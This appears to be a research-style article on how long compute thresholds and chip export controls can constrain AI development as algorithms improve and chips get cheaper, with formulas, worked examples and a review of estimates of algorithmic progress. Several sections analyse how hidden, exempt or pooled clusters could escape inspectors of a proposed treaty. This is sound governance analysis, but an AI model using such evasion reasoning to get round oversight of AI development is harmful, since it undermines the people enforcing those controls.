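# How long compute limits on AI can last as algorithms improve and chips spread

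## Why limits on computing power are proposed, and why they weaken

AI models learn by doing arithmetic on data, and training the most capable ones takes so much of it that developers must run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This computing power is called "compute". Because chips are physical goods that inspectors can count, governments have begun to use compute to regulate AI, and some researchers want to use it to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built. Proposals would limit how much computation may go into a model or who may have the chips. Both kinds of limit weaken over time as developers find ways to reach the same ability with less computation, chips get cheaper, and more countries learn to make them.

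### What training compute is and what it buys

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. Engineers measure chip speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has covered and chip speed to how fast it travels. A cluster of chips that performs 10^20 FLOP/s would need a million seconds, about twelve days, to perform 10^26 FLOP at full speed. It would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their peak.

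Running a trained model, called inference, takes computing power beyond what training used. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while a single inference takes about 3 × 10^11, a trillion times less. With hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can still exceed training compute, but a limit on training compute does not restrict inference.

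Nobody has settled which compute a limit should count. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. The fine-tuning that follows typically uses less than 1% as much compute. But Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, so a rule that counts only pre-training can miss large gains in capability.

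The best models have needed so much compute because of an empirical pattern called scaling laws. Researchers measure a model's "loss", the error in its predictions, and find that it falls smoothly as training compute rises, provided the model and its dataset grow too. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. Steady improvement therefore takes ever larger increases in compute, and developers have paid for them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Chips improved far more slowly, so most of the growth came from buying more of them.

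People care about what a model can do, and loss is only a proxy for that. Particular skills sometimes appear abruptly as compute rises, and researchers dispute how much of the abruptness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. For regulation, it matters more that a scaling law describes only one architecture and one way of training. When someone finds a better method, the whole curve shifts, and the same FLOP count produces a more capable model than before.

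### Why regulators chose it

Compute is one of several inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people, and the others are hard to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published algorithm at almost no cost. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed, which Sastry and colleagues cite as an example of how poorly such controls work. Chips are easier to control because each one can be in only one place, and whoever has it can stop others from using it.

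Developers also estimate how much compute a model will need before they start training, based on the planned architecture and the amount of data. A regulator can therefore ask for notice, or refuse permission, before the model exists. Capability tests are a more natural trigger, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, and their results shift with small changes in wording or when test questions have leaked into the training data.

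Outsiders can check compute, up to a point. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a facility of that size is hard to miss. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so a regulator could calculate total use from their records. Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is running, though, and an owner might put one underground or inside another industrial site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a government that is trying to cheat. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than hunt for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. They think it is difficult to verify that nobody is using the chips for a large training run,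 even when their location is known.

Tracking AI chips is plausible because a handful of companies dominate their design, their fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A single manufacturer produces the large majority of the most advanced chips. A rule that binds these companies reaches nearly every buyer. Training at the top level costs many millions of dollars, so a rule aimed at it doesn't affect universities and small firms, but only as long as prices stay high.

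### Thresholds and chip controls

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the law requires a developer to report a model, imposes further duties on the developer, or forbids the training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Proposed bans tend to have lower thresholds. In 2023, Miotti and Wasil suggested a moratorium on training above 10^24 FLOP, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty with limits well below the EU's threshold.

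Chip controls are rules on who may buy, own or make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. On 7 October 2022 the US government barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. It also restricted the equipment and software that China would need to make its own competitive chips. The rules exempted consumer hardware such as gaming chips.

Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). That comes to about $15 per 10^18 FLOP. The costs below use this 2020 rate to convert FLOP to dollars.

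| Training compute | Beside a familiar model | Cost at GPT-3's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | One-thirtieth of GPT-3 | $150,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | One-third of GPT-3 | $1.5 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | Three times GPT-3 | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Half of GPT-4 | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | Five times GPT-4 | $1.5 billion |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developing it cost "much more" than $100 million. The dollar figures in the right-hand column use a rough rate from 2020. Any fall in the price of computing since then lowers all of them, while the legal thresholds on the left stay the same.

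### What wears the limits down

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and ability in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* FLOP, and those FLOP yield a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i), p = f_a(b)

Here f_h is price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, which determines how many FLOP an investment buys. The other function, f_a, is algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of training compute yields. (Better data can also raise that yield, and most estimates do not separate its effect from that of better algorithms.) Both functions improve with time, so the same money buys a better model each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That drop combines both kinds of improvement on one narrow task, so it is weak evidence of how fast the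 cost of a large language model falls.

A threshold holds *b* fixed, but better algorithms improve the best model that a developer can lawfully train below it each year. Cheaper chips do not improve that model. They allow more people to afford enough computing power to reach the threshold, and they make it easier to cross it with an unmonitored cluster, a group of chips small enough or hidden enough to escape inspection.

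Chip controls act a step earlier, by making *b* costly or unobtainable for a particular buyer. Better algorithms weaken them because a country with few chips gets more out of each one. Cheaper chips also weaken them where the rules still allow some hardware to be sold freely. The spread of chipmaking skill does too, because a country that makes its own chips no longer depends on the suppliers the controls bind.

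The suppliers' hold on chipmaking was weakening by 2023, when a 7-nanometre chip made in China appeared in phones from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Some observers worried that the American controls had sped up China's progress. Others replied, as Sastry and colleagues recount, that China had been working towards independence in chipmaking long before 2022.

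Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises lawmakers to allow for changing the threshold and, if necessary, replacing the metric. Lawmakers could also set the limit in "effective compute", which is indexed to the algorithms of a particular year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. Pistillo and colleagues object that there is no agreed way to calculate it.

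The drawback of lowering a threshold is that it then applies to more developers. Two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time Pistillo and colleagues wrote. If a limit is lowered as algorithms improve, it covers smaller and cheaper training runs, which are also the hardest for inspectors to detect.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match what an existing model can do. For example, a leading laboratory might spend 10^25 FLOP to reach some ability, and a smaller group might reach the same ability a few years later with 10^24. Frontier progress is the yearly efficiency gain available to developers trying to surpass the best existing model. Pilz and colleagues similarly distinguish between an "access effect", by which a given level of performance gets cheaper, and a "performance effect",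 by which a given budget buys more performance. In their model, the same improvement produces both effects.

In practice the two rates can differ. A follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read whatever the leader has published, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. The leader has no one to copy, but it may have methods it keeps to itself. Some changes in method are also scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the amount of compute, so they help a leader more than a small group.

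Catch-up progress matters more for restraint than the leader's own pace, which has more to do with how far ahead the leader stays. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach everyone else later, as the cost falls. They conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". How long depends on how quickly the computing power needed for those abilities falls to what a smaller or more secretive developer can obtain.

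An exception arises if a worldwide cap takes effect before anyone has built the dangerous system. People working below the cap then have nothing to copy and must work out the methods themselves, which is closer to making frontier progress with little compute. At the other extreme, a developer may publish a model's parameters, making it an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can run. Nobody then needs to train an equivalent, and a limit on training does not stop people from running the copies.

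### Putting a rate on it

Researchers state the speed of these changes as either a halving time or a yearly multiple. The halving time is how long it takes for the compute needed for a given result to fall by half. Some papers call the same figure a doubling time because they count the rise in efficiency. The yearly multiple is the factor by which efficiency rises in a year, and it equals 2 raised to the power of 12 divided by the halving time in months. For example, a hypothetical halving time of 8 months gives 1.5 halvings a year. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, efficiency improves about 2.8× a year and the compute requirement falls by roughly 65%.

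How many years a fixed limit remains a barrier depends on whom it is meant to stop, as well as on how fast the computing power needed to build a given AI system falls. A government with its own chip factories may need only a small fall before the limit stops mattering to it, whereas a small group with a few gaming chips would have to wait for a very large one.

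## Calculating how long a limit lasts

A limit on compute works for as long as the people it targets cannot gather enough computing power to build the system in question. Let C be the training compute that a dangerous capability first needs, B the compute that an actor outside the inspectors' view can muster, and r the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement has fallen to C/r^t. The limit fails when that equals B, which gives

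t = log(C/B) / log(r)

Nobody knows C, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges for superintelligence and for an automated AI researcher. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a tenfold error in C or B moves the date by only about two years if the requirement falls 3× a year. An error in r matters more because it rescales the whole answer. Going from 3× to 10× a year cuts every duration by more than half. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of r from 3× to 60× a year, which come from statistical comparisons of released models.

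### Sixteen chips for a year

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty under which anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal total speed, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. An owner who ran all 16 for a year at 40% of that peak would get

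16 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 s) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose, for illustration, that the dangerous capability initially takes 10^26 FLOP, about five times what GPT-4 took. The owner of the 16 chips would have 500 times too little compute. That gap would close in 5.7 years if it shrank 3× a year, 2.7 years at 10× and 1.5 years at 60×.

These are the dates on which the owner could start a year-long run, so the finished model comes later, by an amount that depends on r. When methods improve very quickly, the owner can finish sooner by waiting for better ones and then training for a shorter time. If the owner must fix the method at the start of the run, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln(r) years, or about eleven months at 3×, five months at 10× and three months at 60×. The model would then be finished after 6.7, 3.5 and 2.1 years, respectively.

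The institute estimates that this cluster of 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the treaty's ceiling on training. In the treaty's notes, Scher and colleagues base this on 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak, which they call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 16-bit arithmetic at full peak would take about the same time (731 days). At 40% of peak, the run would take about two and a half years in 8-bit arithmetic and five years in 16-bit.

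In the worked example, an owner who can train in 8-bit arithmetic at the same 40% utilization gets 4 × 10^23 FLOP a year and reaches the goal about seven and a half months sooner if algorithms improve 3× a year. The treaty counts 8-bit operations in full, so using them doesn't let the owner perform more operations under the ceiling.

### When the threshold fails and when monitoring fails

The calculation so far covers monitoring failure, where a dangerous model can be trained on a cluster that inspectors do not see. Barnett points out that as compute requirements fall, a dangerous model may eventually also fit under the legal threshold, and a developer could then train it in a monitored data centre without breaking any rule. This is threshold failure. The same formula gives the date of either failure, with B set to the legal threshold for threshold failure and to the amount of compute a hidden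 or exempt cluster can supply for monitoring failure.

The table gives the number of years until the clusters can produce a capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP. Each cluster runs for one year at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

| Who trains the model | FLOP available | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful developer, threshold of 10^25 | 10^25 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
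| Lawful developer, threshold of 10^24 | 10^24 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden cluster of 100 H100s | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Exempt cluster of 16 H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Which failure comes first depends on how good the inspectors are. Under a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the break-even point is a cluster of about 80 H100s, which would perform that much computation in a year. If inspectors miss clusters larger than this, monitoring fails first; if they reliably find them all, the threshold fails first, and regulators can respond by lowering it. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The regime would delay a government that hid 1,000 chips by less than two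 years, even at 3× a year, so the 5.7 years in the bottom row applies to the exempt cluster and is not the lifetime of the treaty.

Cutting a threshold tenfold postpones threshold failure by 2.1 years at 3× a year, 1.0 year at 10× and 0.56 years at 60×, wherever the threshold starts. Some proposals plan for repeated cuts. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower its computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. To keep the best lawful model's ability constant, the agency would have to halve the limit every seven and a half months at 3× a year and every two months at 60×. The two-month pace is faster than most international bodies reach agreement.

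Lowering the threshold doesn't help with monitoring failure, because a secret project already ignores it. Inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms improve 3× a year, the cluster size worth monitoring also shrinks threefold each year. Starting from 16 H100s, it falls to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. They allow for a tighter limit of 8 chips. Halving the exempt cluster size makes the limit last about seven and a half months longer at 3× a year and two months longer at 60×.

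Pooling helps an evader because B grows with the number of small clusters a developer can link over ordinary networks. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000, at perhaps 30% extra cost. At 3× a year, having 20 clusters instead of one brings the date forward by 2.7 years, while a 30% overhead delays it by less than three months. How well such training works at large scale therefore matters far more than a modest loss of efficiency.

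### Actors with a fixed budget of money

The formula treats B as constant, which suits an actor who bought chips before a ban and cannot replace them. Someone with a fixed amount of money to spend can buy more computing speed each year. If price-performance improves by a factor h each year, the two improvements multiply:

t = log(C/B) / log(r × h)

Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling in the price-performance of machine-learning chips about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which makes h about 1.4. Scher and Thiergart use 1.3. With these values, a buyer who can afford 16 H100s today closes the 500-fold gap in 4.3 to 4.6 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, instead of 5.7. At 10× a year the wait drops from 2.7 years to about 2.4, and at 60× from 1.5 to 1.4. Cheaper hardware therefore shortens the wait considerably if algorithms improve slowly, but hardly at all if they improve at the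 fastest rates in the literature.

The effect of falling prices depends on how a rule defines the exempt cluster. The draft treaty limits its total speed to 16 H100-equivalents, so cheaper chips do not raise B for anyone who stays within the exemption. But they let more people afford such a cluster, so inspectors would need to watch more places.

### Who gains from better methods

The calculation covers one actor at a time, but better methods are available to everyone who can learn of them. Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, which makes a given level of performance cheaper, from a performance effect, which raises the performance a given budget can achieve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress both from the drop in compute needed to match earlier models and from the rise in ability among models trained with equal compute.

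Monitoring fails when the access effect lets someone with little computing power train a model that once required much more. Threshold failure comes from the performance effect, which makes models more capable even when lawful developers train right up to the legal limit and no further. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, then after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start.

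In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large investor gains a capability first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual, although none of them increases their spending. Under the formula, the delay between two actors with compute B₁ and B₂ is log(B₁/B₂)/log(r). This doesn't depend on C, so one can estimate how long a leader stays ahead without knowing how much compute the capability needs. A leader who trains with 10^26 FLOP is 5.7 years ahead of the owner of 16 H100s if the compute needed falls 3× a year, and 1.5 years ahead if it falls 60× a year.

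The leader could use that time to prepare defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, since a very capable protein model may still fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. The lead can also shrink when performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers for handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best-funded groups had little to gain from further improvement while everyone else caught up.

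In practice, leaders increase their spending and keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy makes r lower for followers than for the leader, which lengthens the delay. Higher spending by the leader widens the performance gap, but it does not postpone the date when a small actor reaches a fixed capability, because that date depends on the small actor's own budget.

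Two cases fall outside this pattern. First, some harmful abilities may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at about 10^20 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would perform that in under five hours. No plausible threshold covers a specialised biological model of that size. Second, Barnett notes that a stolen or published model may run on only a few chips after taking 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

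### If the rate does not stay constant

A single value of r averages over years in which progress was probably quite uneven. When the rate varies, the limit fails once the product of the yearly factors reaches C/B. One large discovery can take several years off a limit at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut training requirements by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A discovery of that size would shorten the limit in the 16-chip example by 1.8 years at 3× a year, with little warning.

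A compute limit could also lower r. Researchers test new methods by training models, so restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. If r fell to 1.5 on the day the limit took effect, the 500-fold gap would take 15 years to close. AI systems that can do AI research would instead raise r, possibly well above its historical range.

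If algorithmic progress keeps slowing, a limit can last indefinitely. Suppose the requirement falls threefold in the first year, and each year's improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a fifth smaller than the last. The total improvement then approaches 3^5, or 243, and never reaches the required 500, so the 16-chip owner would never succeed with a year-long run. If the requirement instead falls tenfold in the first year, with the same slowdown, the owner would succeed after three and a half years, less than a year later than at a constant rate. Historical averages can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because whether a limit lasts a long time depends on progress years after the data end.

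### The human brain as evidence about the minimum

Progress would also stop if training requirements reached a floor. The floor would preserve a limit only if it lay above B, since otherwise an evader could still muster enough compute and the limit would fail. Nobody has derived a theoretical minimum for a general intelligence, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation.

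Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He bases this mainly on the number of signals sent between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed.

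The estimate for running a brain becomes one for training when multiplied by the time a person takes to learn. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, includes such a "lifetime anchor" among six ways of estimating the compute for a transformative model, meaning one whose effects would reshape society. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines this anchor as the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so

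10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

That total, 10^24 FLOP, equals the training ceiling in the draft treaty, and 16 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak would take five years to reach it. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed widens the result to between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The same cluster would need 18 days to reach the lower figure and 500 years to reach the upper one. Other methods widen the range further. For example, scaling up from neural-network models of the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

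None of these figures is a true minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer. The brain evolved under limits on energy, volume and genome size, and evolution could not redesign it from scratch, so a more efficient design may well exist.

The most serious objection to the lifetime figure is that its 32-year tally leaves out evolution, which shaped the newborn brain's structure, drives and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's "evolution anchor" counts the computation of every nervous system since the first neurons and comes to about 10^41 FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude above the lifetime figure. Her median estimates for scaled-up neural networks fall in between, from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. Much of that spread comes from how long a model must act before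 it learns whether it did well, since useful abilities may involve planning over months or years.

How far the objection raises the floor depends on what evolution passed on. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to specify the strength of each of the brain's 10^14 connections. It can carry a layout and a set of learning rules, and the rest has to come from experience. If so, much of evolution's work resembles the research needed to find a good training method, which developers don't have to repeat for each model. They might need a very long time to find an equally good method, but the compute needed to train a model with it could still be close to the lifetime figure.

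Estimates of the brain's lifetime computation are little help in determining whether 16 chips could ever finish the training in a year. The requirement would have to fall from 10^26 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the lower figure is within the range of those estimates. If the minimum were 10^24 FLOP, 16 chips could never finish in a year, but 80 could. The brain therefore gives no grounds for assuming that requirements will stop falling at a level that keeps small clusters harmless.

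### A much cheaper paradigm

The formula describes a compute requirement that shrinks gradually as researchers refine existing methods, but a different kind of AI might start out needing far less compute. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a method resembling the brain's own would need little. If he is right, a high requirement reflects the inefficiency of today's methods, and thresholds based on current models would be a poor guide to what a future model needs.

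Others share part of this expectation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the right comparison for training lies somewhere between evolution and a human childhood, according to *Bio Anchors*, an account of his dispute with Cotra's method. He also expects new paradigms, on balance, to speed AI up. Scher and colleagues think alternatives to deep learning would probably use far less computing power, and they accept that their treaty would fail if one succeeded. They therefore propose restricting the research as well as the chips. Barnett calls a successful alternative speculative but considers its effects almost impossible to reverse.

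Trends in existing models can't be used to estimate how likely such a discovery is, so it can only enter the calculation as an assumed risk. If there is a 5% chance each year of discovering a method that fits on 16 chips, a limit that would otherwise last 5.7 years has a one-in-four chance of failing early. The 1.5-year limit at 60× has only about a one-in-thirteen chance, because ordinary progress ends it sooner. If research restrictions slowed r to 1.5 and stretched the limit to 15 years, the same 5% annual chance would make early failure more likely than not.

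## Statistical estimates from released models

Most published values of r, the factor by which compute requirements fall each year, come from comparing already released models. A researcher collects each model's release date, its score on some test and an estimate of its training compute, then works out how much less compute later models needed for the same score. This method is cheap and can cover many years because the researcher doesn't have to train any models. But developers decided for commercial reasons how much compute to use and how much to disclose, so the data don't come from a controlled experiment. Central estimates of r range from under 3× to about 60× a year.

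### A scaling law with a date in it

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered more than 400 language models tested on standard texts from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of these, from 2012 to 2023, came with enough information to use. They measured each model's performance by its loss, or prediction error.

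They began with a scaling law for the loss L of a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D pieces of training text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the error shrinks as the model and dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data. A model from year Y performs as if it had N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) parameters, where Y₀ is a reference year and α′ is a yearly growth rate, and the dataset gets a similar multiplier. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of "effective compute".

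In the fit, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The owner of 16 H100s in the previous section, who needs requirements to fall 500-fold, would wait 6.3 years at the central rate and between 3.4 and 10.7 years across the interval.

The central figure is fairly stable. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that best predicted held-out models gave a median of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With updated data, Epoch AI's central estimate is now 3× a year, with an interval of 1.5× to 64×.

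The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from fine-tuning and from teaching models to reason at length before answering. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data. More fundamentally, methods improved during the same years that developers scaled up, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues warn that their results are not compelling evidence that developers could train extremely small models to match much larger ones, which someone evading a compute limit with a small cluster would need to do.

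### Did the best laboratories need less compute?

The formula treats all models from the same date as equally well made. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that each chooses its dataset and compute knowing how good its methods are. Suppose the laboratory with the best methods can lead the market using a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs a huge one to keep up. Their models score about the same, so the fit shows little benefit from extra data and attributes too much of the improvement over the years to better methods.

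The bias can also go the other way. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the biggest datasets, the fit attributes the methods' gains to data and underestimates the rate of progress. Whitfill proves, under mild assumptions, that the direction of the bias depends on whether good methods and large datasets tend to occur together, which he says is hard to know.

He offers one piece of evidence that the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments put β, the benefit of more data, at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a value nine times too small makes progress look about nine times too fast. If the halving time were nine times longer, it would be just over six years, and the 16-chip limit would last 56 years.

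Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The calculation also covers only progress in using data. In his simulations, the bias could run in either direction. With true progress of 45% a year, the fit gave 93% when better methods coincided with smaller datasets and 16.5% when they coincided with larger ones. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ, so they illustrate the bias but can't be used to correct the estimates. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, nevertheless called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

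*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates differences between developers by fitting a separate term for each, alongside the progress they all share. The least compute that reached a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, still fell rapidly. Among the top models, whose training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, most of the improvement came from scale. Shared progress and private methods mattered much more among small, efficient models, the kind someone evading compute limits would train.

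### Twelve Llama models

Any single test soon becomes too easy, so it can't track progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind again led by Ho, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It gives each model a number for capability and each test a number for difficulty. A model should score 50% on a test when the two numbers are equal, and its score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability exceeds the test's difficulty. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

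The team then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year while k stays the same, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To measure k without mixing in better methods, the team compared models of different sizes that one developer had built in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so

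exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year

Small errors in k change the estimated rate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gives k = 0.20 and a rate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a rate of 20×. The 95% intervals across the three families run from 1× to 50×. The team are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. The estimated rate therefore depends heavily on 12 of the 179 models in the dataset, and four of those 12 could more than triple it.

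Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Estimating k from every model with known compute gives 2.7× a year, which is probably too low because bigger models also tended to use better methods, so some of the gain from those methods is counted as gain from compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×. Following the models with the best methods, instead of the most capable ones, gives 9×.

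The team also checked the rate directly by taking models within a narrow band of capability, picking out each one that used less compute than any before it, and fitting a line through them. Across ten bands, the compute required fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The team consider this check quite unreliable, as one of their examples shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold drop every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million, times a year.

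For a legal threshold, the more useful result may be the yearly rise in b, the capability gained at constant compute. At 0.3 units a year, developers who never increased their compute would need about three and a half years to get from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's. The estimates for the three families range from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the time needed could be from two to ten years.

### The cheapest model at each level

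Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relied mainly on this kind of direct comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten tests. For each level of the index, he estimated how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it had fallen.

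In Scher's data, for example, the first model to reach a score of 30 came out on 24 December 2024, and 31 models had reached it by the time he wrote. Five of them, including the first, set a new low for compute at that level, the last on 10 September 2025. A line through those five falls about sevenfold in eight and a half months, or 17× a year. The table shows this level and four others.

| Index score reached | Models on the fitted line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
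|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |

Scher averaged the levels' slopes on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by how much he trusted it. That gave 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×. The unweighted median is 16×. Much of the difference comes from the level at 45, and without it the weighted average would fall to about 25×. His own estimate for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

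As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion pieces of text, which took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, including an allowance for fine-tuning. Qwen3-30B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. Because it also outperformed the older model, the compute needed for a given performance fell at a rate of at least 46× a year between the two. If progress were as slow as Whitfill's ninefold correction suggests, the saving over the same period would have been about 7%. One pair of models can't establish a trend, especially since Scher picked this pair partly because both were near the efficiency frontier, but the result is hard to reconcile with the slowest estimated rates.

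### Objections to the fast estimate

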